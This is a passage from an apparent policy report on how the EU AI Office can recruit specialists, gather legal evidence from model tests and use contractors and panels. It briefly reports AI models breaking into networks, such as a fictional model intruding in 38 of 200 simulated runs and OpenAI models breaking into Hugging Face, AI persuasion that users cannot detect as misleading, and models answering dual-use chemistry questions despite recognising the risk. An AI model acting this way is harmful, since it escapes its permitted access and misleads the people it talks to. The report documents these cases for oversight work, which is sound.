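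| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Measured separately in each study, AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

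The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but this is based on only 13 group averages and doesn't prove that the claims caused the effect.

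The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, participants gave 21.3p more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as canvassers. A statistician at a regulator would put more weight on the difference of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. At the top of that range, AI's effect of 21.3p would be less than twice as large.

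Running such a study takes skills that machine-learning engineers rarely learn. The researchers had to recruit thousands of participants, get ethical approval, match strangers for live conversations, and register their main analyses in advance so that they could not later pick whichever gave the most flattering result.

They also had to consider that conversations with the same canvasser are not independent. The 18 canvassers held 1,020 conversations in the donation experiment, or about 57 each. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per canvasser and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between canvassers. If ρ were just 2%, the 1,020 conversations would be equivalent to only about 480 independent ones. The researchers accounted for this by including each persuader in their statistical model.

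Dropouts can also distort the result. In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out after talking to AI than after talking to a human. The researchers checked how much this could matter by making pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts, and AI still did better.

The study has real limits. The canvassers had to type, although much of their experience was probably in speaking to people. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Outsiders can reanalyse the published data, but they cannot reassess most of the conversations because AISI does not share the transcripts.

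The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions. In this group, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. A provider could fairly cite this to argue that the risk is modest. A regulator could reply that a campaign only needs the effect to last until polling day, and that people may talk to a chatbot every day, whereas the study did not test daily use.

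The experiment measured persuasion, and persuading someone to give to charity is not harmful manipulation. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. This result got less attention but may be the most relevant one for a regulator. If people can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them, a regulator can't rely on users to report it and would need staff who can set up an experiment to detect it.

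### Turning test results into legal evidence

Suppose the AI Office wants to fine Halden, the fictional provider whose model broke into a simulated network in 38 of 200 runs. Halden's lawyers would probably first ask which model the Office tested.

A product's name is a poor way to identify an AI system, because providers often change the weights, instructions, filters or servers behind it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied an identifier that OpenAI attaches to answers to indicate the configuration that produced them. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they found no name stable enough to rely on, even among versions that OpenAI labels with a fixed date. When the identifier changes, the model may still behave the same, but an outsider cannot show that it does.

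In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version later replaced it.

The AI Office is in a stronger position than an outside researcher because it can set conditions when it demands access to a model. It could tell Halden to keep the tested version unchanged and provide its hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. If Halden later presents a different model as the one tested, the codes will not match.

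The Office then needs a chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) start from the normal practice for digital evidence of hashing a file on receipt, storing it where nobody can alter it, and logging every transfer. They also rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of a chip's memory may be gone before the next request, and the full text the model saw is usually lost unless someone recorded it. Weights and training data last much longer, but usually only the provider has them. Investigators should therefore collect whatever will disappear first, even if more durable evidence would prove more.

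The proposal is untested on real investigations, and it treats an outside regulator as seeing only a model's answers and able to reach only low-confidence conclusions. The AI Office can demand much more than a model's answers, provided it has staff who know what to ask for.

Another team should be able to reproduce the result, though not necessarily the same transcripts, since a model may respond differently each time. If Halden's expert repeated the 200 runs under the same conditions, anything from about 23 to 53 successes would be consistent with the original 38. The record therefore has to include everything that could affect the success rate. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a good list of what to record for developers' own tests, including the exact model build, prompts, tool settings, scoring rules, individual outputs and known failures. Investigators should meet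 the same standard.

A complete log can still fail to prove the point at issue. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues this about human oversight of high-risk systems, but the problem is general. For example, if the legal question is whether an employee could have intervened, a log might show that the employee clicked "approve" at 14:03 but not whether the warning was on the screen.

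Under the European Commission's procedural rules, the experts who read the unredacted file for Halden when it uses its right to reply cannot be its employees. Halden itself receives redacted copies of the documents cited in the preliminary findings. The specialist's records therefore have to make sense to a skilled outsider who cannot freely discuss the file with Halden's engineers.

The case may then go to judges, who can be very demanding about technical analysis. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion, mainly over rebates to computer makers that it believed shut out a competitor. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a lower court's decision to annul the fine. Part of the case depended on an economic test of whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched Intel's offers. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Intel's EUR 1 Billion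 Fine Overturned*, the lower court found errors in the Commission's calculations, weak extrapolation from its data, and a lack of evidence for the whole period.

An AI case could easily fail in the same way. If the Office tested Halden's model in March, the results alone would not show that the company had been breaking the law since January. The specialist would need earlier versions of the model, or evidence that nothing relevant had changed.

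Judges also have to be able to follow the explanation without knowing how a neural network works. They can understand, for example, that a model that refused six of ten tasks attempted only four. The specialist should also explain the weaknesses of the Office's own test, because Halden's experts will point them out.

### Which risks to hire for first

With so few posts, hiring a virologist may mean not hiring an expert on discrimination. The call is open to both, but people who follow the Office disagree about which should come first.

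One side wants specialists in catastrophic risks, because a disaster could kill many people and be impossible to reverse, and few other public bodies in Europe can examine the models that might contribute to one. Data-protection and consumer bodies already handle many everyday harms, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that national authorities generally enforce the rules on high-risk products. The danger also became harder to dismiss after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said "We got lucky this time" and called the break-in a warning shot on two of the main systemic risks.

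The other side starts from harms that are already happening. If a hiring tool rejects a woman because of her sex, she is harmed now, and an investigator can prove it without forecasting what future models will do. A bias in one widely used model can also spread to hundreds of products. National authorities may not be ready to help. Rost reports that only three of the 27 member states had designated both of their required authorities by early 2025. That figure is old, but it is a reason not to assume that others will do the work. He also points out that migration and border enforcement, where people have the least power to object, received exemptions from restrictions on biometric identification.

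The case for putting catastrophic risks first seems stronger for the unit that tests frontier models, because its tests take months to build and few other bodies could run equivalent ones. But the Digital Omnibus weakened the argument that other bodies can deal with discrimination. If a provider sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office may now be the tool's only supervisor.

Some staff could work on both kinds of risk. To test a hiring tool for discrimination, a social scientist could submit identical applications under men's and women's names, much as Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to different persuaders. If the tool recommends 50% of the men and 45% of the women, the test would need roughly 1,600 applications under each set of names to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Someone who can design that experiment can probably also design one on manipulation,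 with a discrimination lawyer or a psychologist advising as needed. The Office should probably still hire the virologist early, even though a virologist could work on only one kind of risk. Before the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, it also needs to have people who can test for discrimination.

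## How governments recruit and pay AI specialists

The AI Office plans to fill its 2027 posts with contract agents, who are EU employees on fixed-term contracts. AISI hires into the British civil service, but adds technical tests and an unusual pay supplement. An invented applicant, Marta, can show how the two procedures differ. She is a Portuguese machine-learning engineer in Lisbon with eight years' experience, and she speaks Portuguese and English.

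### Applying to the AI Office

Applicants to the July 2026 call had until midday on 8 September to fill in an online form. They also had to register with EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, by applying for one of its permanently open contract-staff profiles, because the European Commission selects only people in EPSO's database.

Marta then waits for a post to become vacant. When one does, recruiters search the forms for the best-matched candidates and may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. Marta can apply before passing the test, but the Commission cannot hire her until she passes it, and passing does not guarantee her a job. The call mentions no coding exercise or research sample, so the interview may be the recruiters' only chance to learn whether she can evaluate a model.

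Applicants must be EU citizens, have met any military-service obligations, and supply character references. They also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Legal officers must have a law degree and at least two years of relevant experience, but the call sets no required subject or minimum years of experience for technology specialists.

If the Commission hires Marta, she will get a one-year contract in Brussels that can be extended to a maximum of six years in total. Contract agents in some EU offices and agencies can get indefinite contracts, according to another AI Office vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026). Despite its name, the AI Office is part of the Commission itself, so the six-year limit applies.

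The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to change, postpone or stop the recruitment. A candidate could pass the test and the interview and still not be hired because there is no money for the post. Even if the funding is approved, a job starting in January 2027 would begin nearly four months after the application deadline, and one starting at the end of that year would begin almost 16 months after it.

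### What the AI Office pays

Technology specialists belong to function group IV, the highest of the four groups of contract agents. Their entry grade depends on how long they have worked. The grades below come from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). According to euemployment.eu, an unofficial guide, the same rules apply across EU bodies. The salaries come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025).

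| Professional experience | Entry grade | Basic monthly salary | Basic yearly salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,392 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,410 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | €77,335 |

These rates date from July 2025. In *US Flash July 2026* (2026), the staff union Union Syndicale expected the next annual update to raise them by more than 3%, backdated to July 2026.

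With eight years' experience, Marta would start at grade 14 whether she was a competent evaluator or one of the best in Europe. According to AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, staff then move up one step within their grade every two years. Her first step would raise her pay by about €105 a month.

EU employees pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and their employer deducts it before paying them. The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom, ECSC) No 260/68 of the Council* (1968) sets 14 rates, from 8% to 45%, each of which applies only to income within its band. To keep up with pay, the EU multiplies the old band limits by a coefficient, currently 7.8037. The 8% band now runs from about €155 to €2,743 a month, and the 10% band from there to €3,778.

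Suppose Marta is single. Her taxable income is her salary minus 10% for expenses and minus her pension and insurance contributions. The pension contribution was due to rise to 14.1% of basic salary in July 2026, and if insurance takes another 2.5%, her taxable income is about €3,695 a month. Her monthly tax is then

0.08 × (2,743 − 155) + 0.10 × (3,695 − 2,743) ≈ €302,

or 6% of her basic salary. She would take home about €3,900 a month before allowances, minus a small solidarity levy. The 45% rate starts at about €9,815 of taxable income a month, which is more than the highest basic salary any contract agent can earn.

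Allowances can raise pay considerably. Most people who move to Belgium for the job get an expatriation allowance of at least €715 a month. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) lists monthly family allowances of €241 plus 2% of basic salary for the household and €527 for each child. If Marta had two children, these family allowances would give her about €1,396 more a month, untaxed, which is almost as much as the difference in basic salary between grade 14 and grade 16. Pay therefore depends on career length and family size, with very little room to pay more for a rare skill.

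### Applying to AISI

Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI) send a CV and a short written statement. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, they then take one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. For the Model Transparency team, AISI lists up to six stages, including a research interview and a behavioural interview.

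AISI's application process takes more work for the applicant than the AI Office's, so the number of steps can't be what makes the AI Office slow to hire. The important difference is that AISI usually recruits for a particular job and has people ready to interview for it, while the AI Office collects names for jobs that may open later.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors visas. Applicants for non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some roles also require national security vetting. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist living abroad could therefore move straight into many technical jobs, but probably not into the most sensitive ones.

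Most AISI offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers interested in controlling future AI agents, breaks this down into a civil-service base salary and a technical allowance. At the bottom of Level 4, the sum is

£47,355 + £37,645 = £85,000.

The allowance is ordinary pay, which staff can spend as they like, but AISI pays its 28.97% pension contribution only on the base salary. At this level, the contribution is £13,719 a year, compared with £24,625 if AISI contributed on the whole salary.

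A rise in civil-service base pay doesn't necessarily increase total pay. In the Model Transparency vacancy, which closed in June 2026, the base at Level 4 was £44,195 and the allowance started at £40,805. The newer base is £3,160 higher, but the starting allowance is lower by the same amount, so staff gain only about £915 a year in extra pension contributions.

### Comparing the offers

At €1.15 to the pound, £85,000 is about €97,800, or 62% more than Marta's basic salary in Brussels. But British income tax and National Insurance would take about £25,000 of it. After tax and insurance, and before pension contributions, her pay at AISI would be about a quarter higher than in Brussels, or only about a tenth higher if she gets the minimum expatriation allowance there. Britain is also more expensive. The EU's correction coefficients, which adjust pay and pensions for local prices, are 123 for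 the United Kingdom and 100 for Belgium, so she might well have a higher standard of living in Brussels.

AISI's advantage is larger for people who are more skilled than their years of experience suggest. If AISI's managers thought Marta was exceptional, they could offer her up to £145,000, almost half of it as an allowance. The AI Office would still have to start her at grade 14.

Neither body pays close to what the leading companies do. Transformer reported in 2025 that technical workers there could easily earn seven-figure dollar packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions. These packages often include shares, so they are not directly comparable with a salary. Even so, $1 million is about 14 times Marta's basic pay in Brussels and about five times the top of AISI's range. Moving from the AI Office's basic salary to AISI's £85,000 would close only about 5% of the gap between her basic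 pay and a $1 million package.

### How the AI Office's recruitment has gone

The European Commission recruited 27 technology specialists through two rounds of hiring in March and July 2024. *The AI Office is hiring*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 27 March as the deadline for the first call. On 12 December, more than eight months later, the Commission described that call as still "undergoing recruitment".

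The senior posts took even longer to fill. The AI Safety unit, which does most of the model testing, had no permanent head when the Office took shape in June 2024. In December 2025 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, to the post (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the AI Act's duties on model providers had applied for four months.

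The Lead Scientific Adviser guides the AI Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing and evaluation. Applications closed on 13 December 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). The European Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment more than 19 months later, in late July 2026, days before its enforcement powers began.

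Abate's credentials suit the job. He is a professor of computer science at Oxford, known for work on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI, and he has a doctorate from Berkeley. The Commission eventually found a well-qualified scientist, so the vacancy is better evidence of slow hiring than of low standards.

### Why hiring has been slow

Hiring delays are the best-documented problem, because the dates are public. Delay also partly causes further delay, since good applicants stop waiting. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while their applications went through. If one in ten of the remaining good applicants accepted another offer each month, 81% would still be available after two months, but only 39% after nine. Applicants with the most offers probably leave first.

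Public recruitment is often slow, as Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* noted during the 2024 complaints. This makes the Commission's delay less surprising, but the delay is still harmful. AISI is also part of a government, yet within three months of its founding its staff had more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, according to Petropoulos and Reddel's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*.

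Low pay is the most popular explanation. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. Companies do pay far more than the AI Office, but it is less clear how much this gap explains. AISI's salaries are also a small fraction of company pay, and for a mid-career specialist like Marta they may be worth no more than the AI Office's after tax and living costs.

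Pay is an even weaker explanation for the adviser vacancy. The post was at grade AD13 on the officials' scale, which now starts at €16,523 a month, and Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it had attracted dozens of applications. Some applicants may have been unsuitable, and the salary may have deterred stronger candidates. But the Commission had people to interview and still took more than a year and a half to announce a choice.

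The nationality rules limit recruitment more directly, because the call is open only to EU citizens. This excludes Americans, Canadians, Indians and British citizens, including the many British people who work at Google DeepMind or AISI in London. EU law allows exceptions, but they can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after a backlash in which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, objected to the choice of a non-European. An official who remembers this would hesitate to propose an American to oversee American AI companies.

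There is also reportedly pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, though the evidence for this is thinner. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer he doubted there was any formal rule and thought an unspoken political wish for diversity was much more likely. If he is right, this may have slowed some decisions, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, calls the pool of AI experts with European nationality "very small". She also says they often leave for better-paid jobs in the United States or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels. This is informed opinion rather than a count, and the AI Office needs only dozens of people. But each requirement shrinks the pool. Suppose 5,000 people in the world could do the work. If a fifth are EU citizens, a tenth of those would live in Brussels, and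 three in ten of those would accept the pay, 30 remain. Dropping the citizenship rule would raise that to up to 150, if foreigners were equally willing to come.

The Commission could relax its location requirement more easily than most of its other conditions. The July 2026 call offers posts only in Brussels. AISI's main office is in London, but it lets some staff work in one of six other British cities and allows occasional remote work abroad. Nobody has shown how many people refused a job at the AI Office because of its location, so the main argument for more flexibility is that it would be easy to try.

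None of the people Transformer interviewed blamed short contracts for deterring specialists. Many specialists would probably leave before the six-year limit anyway. The one-year initial contract seems more likely to put people off, since someone with a partner and children would have to move the family to Belgium for a job that might end the following year. The six-year limit matters more for keeping knowledge than for recruitment, because contract agents who joined in late 2024 will have to leave that kind of post by late 2030, however good they are.

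A shortage of money is another obstacle to recruitment. AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised a New York Times investigation that found staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. An office with no authorised posts can't hire even a well-qualified applicant who would accept the pay.

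It is hard to say how much each cause matters because AISI and the Commission differed on nearly all of them. AISI had more money, could recruit from more nationalities, was based in a larger city, and had more freedom over procedure and pay. Separating these causes would require information the Commission has not published, such as how many people turned down offers, at what stage others withdrew, and what reasons they gave. On the present evidence, delay and the citizenship rule seem to matter more than the pay gap between the two public bodies.

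### Why people join anyway

Some people with very good alternatives have joined the AI Office. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the first member of the AI Safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. AISI attracted Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The three AI Office hires show that some people from leading institutions will work there, but they do not prove that recruitment is healthy.

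The EU AI Office's main attraction is probably its power over companies. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) told potential applicants that the Office, unlike the safety institutes, could compel companies to correct or withdraw a model, and that early recruits would have a good chance of leadership roles. AISI instead advertises benefits such as access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish and to pursue research without pressure to ship a product.

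These accounts all come from people trying to recruit, so they are weak evidence of what applicants want. They do fit the choices people made, since someone who cared mainly about money would not have left Google for Brussels. But the attraction has limits, as at least two members of the AI Office left for AISI in 2025.

If specialists come for the work, improving the work also helps recruitment. The work is the AI Office's main selling point, but it was less attractive before August 2026 because the office still depended on companies' consent. Marta would now be joining an office with formal powers and its first large cases. The July 2026 call is the first real test of whether these changes bring in more or better applicants, though its results will not be known until people start work in 2027.

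### What governments have tried, and what they could try

A technical allowance like AISI's is the most direct solution to rigid pay scales. Giving 40 specialists €45,000 each would cost the Commission only €1.8 million a year, about 4% of the €46.5 million the Office started with.

The obstacles to paying specialists more at the Commission are legal and political. EU pay scales are part of the Staff Regulations, and changing the pay rules requires a legislative proposal, according to a European Commission report on pay and recruitment. Other EU employees would also ask why an engineer received an extra €45,000 when the lawyer on the same case received nothing extra. AISI justifies its extra pay by saying that its technical staff need skills outside the normal civil-service framework. The Commission could make the same argument, but it would have to persuade the Parliament and the member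 states.

It could avoid some of this by offering its best candidates temporary posts on the officials' scale, as it did with the adviser. A post at grade AD9 starts at €10,083 a month, twice what Marta would get at grade 14. Such posts are scarcer than contract jobs, and each one given to a specialist leaves one fewer for other candidates. But offering them would require no new pay scale, and a few well-paid senior specialists might attract others who want to learn from them.

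Secondments bring in people who keep their job in a national administration. In a July 2024 call, the European Commission (2024) invited national administrations to propose experts for 20 posts, including six for technology specialists. The secondments lasted a year, extendable for up to four, and all came with allowances. At AMLA in Frankfurt, eligible seconded experts can now get about €180 a day on top of their home salary. Some people would be much better off on these terms than on a contract.

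Secondments to Brussels take specialists whom national administrations also need. If Portugal sends its only model tester, the EU as a whole has no more testers than before, although the tester may return with much better skills. Secondments from companies would add new people, but their independence would be open to question.

Fellowships work more slowly, but they could increase the number of qualified specialists. AISI treats training through MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, as a point in an applicant's favour. The AI Office could fund a similar programme for EU citizens with strong technical backgrounds and no experience of testing models. The Office would lose some fellows to companies, but evaluators who understand the law are useful there too. A fellowship would not ease the Office's immediate shortage of senior staff.

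Freedom from normal hiring procedures seems to have helped AISI a good deal. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the founders freed it from much of Westminster's bureaucracy so that it could act like "great startups within government". American agencies can get direct-hire authority, which lets them skip some of the usual ranking of applicants when a job is hard to fill. The risk is that managers will hire their friends, so a fast procedure still needs a publicly advertised vacancy, the same test for every applicant and a written reason for each choice.

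The United States has also tried fixed terms on a larger scale. In December 2025, the government announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for around two years each, with help from technology companies. Two years gives a recruit time to run several evaluations, and a company engineer might treat a term that short as a break rather than a change of career. But most agencies need people to build and repair ordinary software, and such a programme helps CAISI only if some of the recruits can test frontier models.

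Fast hiring and good salaries can't make up for an unstable or underfunded employer. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole sum would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job would also notice the turnover in the centre's leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

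The easiest remedies for the AI Office need no change in EU law. It could invite promising applicants to take the multiple-choice test as soon as they apply, instead of waiting for a vacancy, and add a short practical exercise, such as finding the faults in a model evaluation. It could also tell shortlisted applicants within eight weeks whether they will get an offer once the budget allows. The six-year limit does not require it to start everyone on a one-year contract. If the Commission offered Marta three years from the start, she would have a much better reason to give up her flat in Lisbon.

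## Outside experts, contractors and independent evaluators

An office that cannot hire enough specialists can still use people who work elsewhere. Some advise it, some build tests for it, and some examine models inside AI companies and publish what they find.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees confidential material | Who chooses the questions | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
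| Scientific Panel | The Commission, for assigned tasks only | Members, under a duty of secrecy | Mostly the AI Office, though the panel can raise alerts | The Commission, for any action it takes |
| AI Office contractors | The Commission | The contractors and the Commission | The Office and the contractors together | The Commission |
| Scale AI, research partner of the US centre | Each side covers its own costs | Scale, which keeps the test questions unpublished | The government picks the field, Scale and its experts the questions | The government, for any decision based on the scores |
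| Evaluators inside companies | Varies; one takes no fee | The evaluators, as far as the company allows | The evaluators, within limits agreed with the company | The evaluators, who can only report |

### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one relevant field, such as model evaluation or the measurement of training computation. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, but the rest can come from anywhere. This allowed the Commission to appoint Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI and whose nationality would rule him out for a technology specialist's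 job.

From the day they apply until the end of their term, members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A past job with a provider does not disqualify them, but they must declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, as well as larger current investments. The Commission publishes these declarations.

The rule covers members' own contracts more clearly than those of their employers. Marius Hobbhahn, who is on the European Commission's list of members, runs Apollo Research, a safety organisation that agreed in November 2026 to assess models inside OpenAI. That autumn, the panel contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, and members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. But people who know the frontier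 companies well are the most likely to have such ties, so the secretariat may have to keep some of the panel's best-informed members off some cases.

Panel members get their travel costs back, but the Commission pays them only when they work as rapporteur (the lead author) or contributor on a task the Office has requested. Most work at universities. If each member gave two days a month, the panel would do about as much work as six or seven full-time employees.

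The panel can send the Office a qualified alert without being asked. According to the Future of Life Institute, a third of the members can also authorise a rapporteur to ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but the Office may refuse. The Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, and the secretariat chooses rapporteurs in consultation with the chair. The panel is therefore less independent of the Office than of the companies.

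Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission appointed the panel's first members only after ten months of that year had passed.

The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members were still working out the scope of their first projects. Their most useful contribution so far is probably the questions they added to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. A good question may take an expert only an hour to write and can determine what the Office learns from months of correspondence.

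### Help from other public bodies

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) coordinated a pool of outside experts who worked on how to decide which models count as general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks (JRC, 2025). Their work informed the Commission's guidelines for providers. The JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a study that JRC staff wrote with the AI Office on how to get meaningful information from tests without overburdening developers. The JRC is part of the Commission, so the Commission is accountable for its work, as it is for the Office's.

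ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the department that houses the AI Office. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But ENISA's job is to help Europe defend its networks, so its main interest in such models differs from the Office's.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives ENISA and the JRC until the end of 2026 to develop a secure testing platform. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to test how well AI tools detect and repair security flaws. They would arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The plan rules out using the platform to check whether models comply with the AI Act.

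The plan also promises an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It would test models for providers that follow the Code of Practice, and it would also support the AI Office's enforcement. These two jobs could conflict, because staff who had judged a model safe for its provider would be poorly placed to re-examine it for the Office.

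National institutes can share methods and findings. Christoph notes that Japan and South Korea also belong to the international network of evaluation bodies. The AI Office can read AISI's published results on Zero Energy for free. But AISI gets its models through agreements with developers, so it probably could not share unpublished transcripts without the developers' permission.

### What the AI Office buys

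In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with safety evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

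For each of the five risks, contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how the harm could happen and which thresholds should cause concern. They then build new tests private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing the risk. The Office can also order difficult one-off work, such as red-teaming or a study of how much a model helps people. Contractors regularly brief the Office on new models and incidents.

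FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot. Its main partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

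Both contracts last about three years. If all six do, the tender is worth about €3 million a year, enough to cover the basic salaries of about 50 specialists at Marta's grade, though fewer after allowances and equipment. The Office could not simply have hired those specialists instead. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology projects, so the contracts do not use up any of the Office's posts.

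Hiring contractors was not especially quick. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and Technopolis held its first project meeting more than four months later, in January 2026. However, some contractors already had finished tests. SecureBio (2026) is supplying its existing Virology Capabilities Test, writing new tests to fill gaps, and measuring how well human experts do on them.

SecureBio also has an earlier contract with the US centre for biological evaluations, and Anthropic uses it as an evaluator. It is therefore writing tests for the AI Office while working with a company the office supervises. This may be proper, and SecureBio can keep the two projects separate. But the AI Office is paying for tests that developers have never seen, so it should check how SecureBio keeps them from Anthropic.

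AISI buys outside work too, although it has far more technical staff than most public bodies in the field. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) announced one such contract. In another notice, DSIT, AISI's parent department, sought suppliers of frontier-model evaluations for a possible contract worth £19.5 million. AISI also paid about £64,000 for an outside review of its own risk-assessment methods, according to Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. Good staff may lead an office to buy more outside work, because they can think of more questions specific enough to put in a contract.

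### A chemistry test from a research partnership

Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark under a research and development agreement it made with the US centre in February 2025. American agencies can contribute staff and facilities under such agreements but cannot pay their partners.

The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts put together the 600 questions in the DualChem benchmark, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop, the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

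Scale does not publish the questions, so that models cannot learn them in training. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good. An official also has to interpret a score of 67%, since accuracy alone does not show whether a model helps with the steps at which most would-be poisoners fail.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. Scale wants to build many more such tests for the government, so it had a commercial reason to claim a larger role for itself.

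### Evaluators inside the companies

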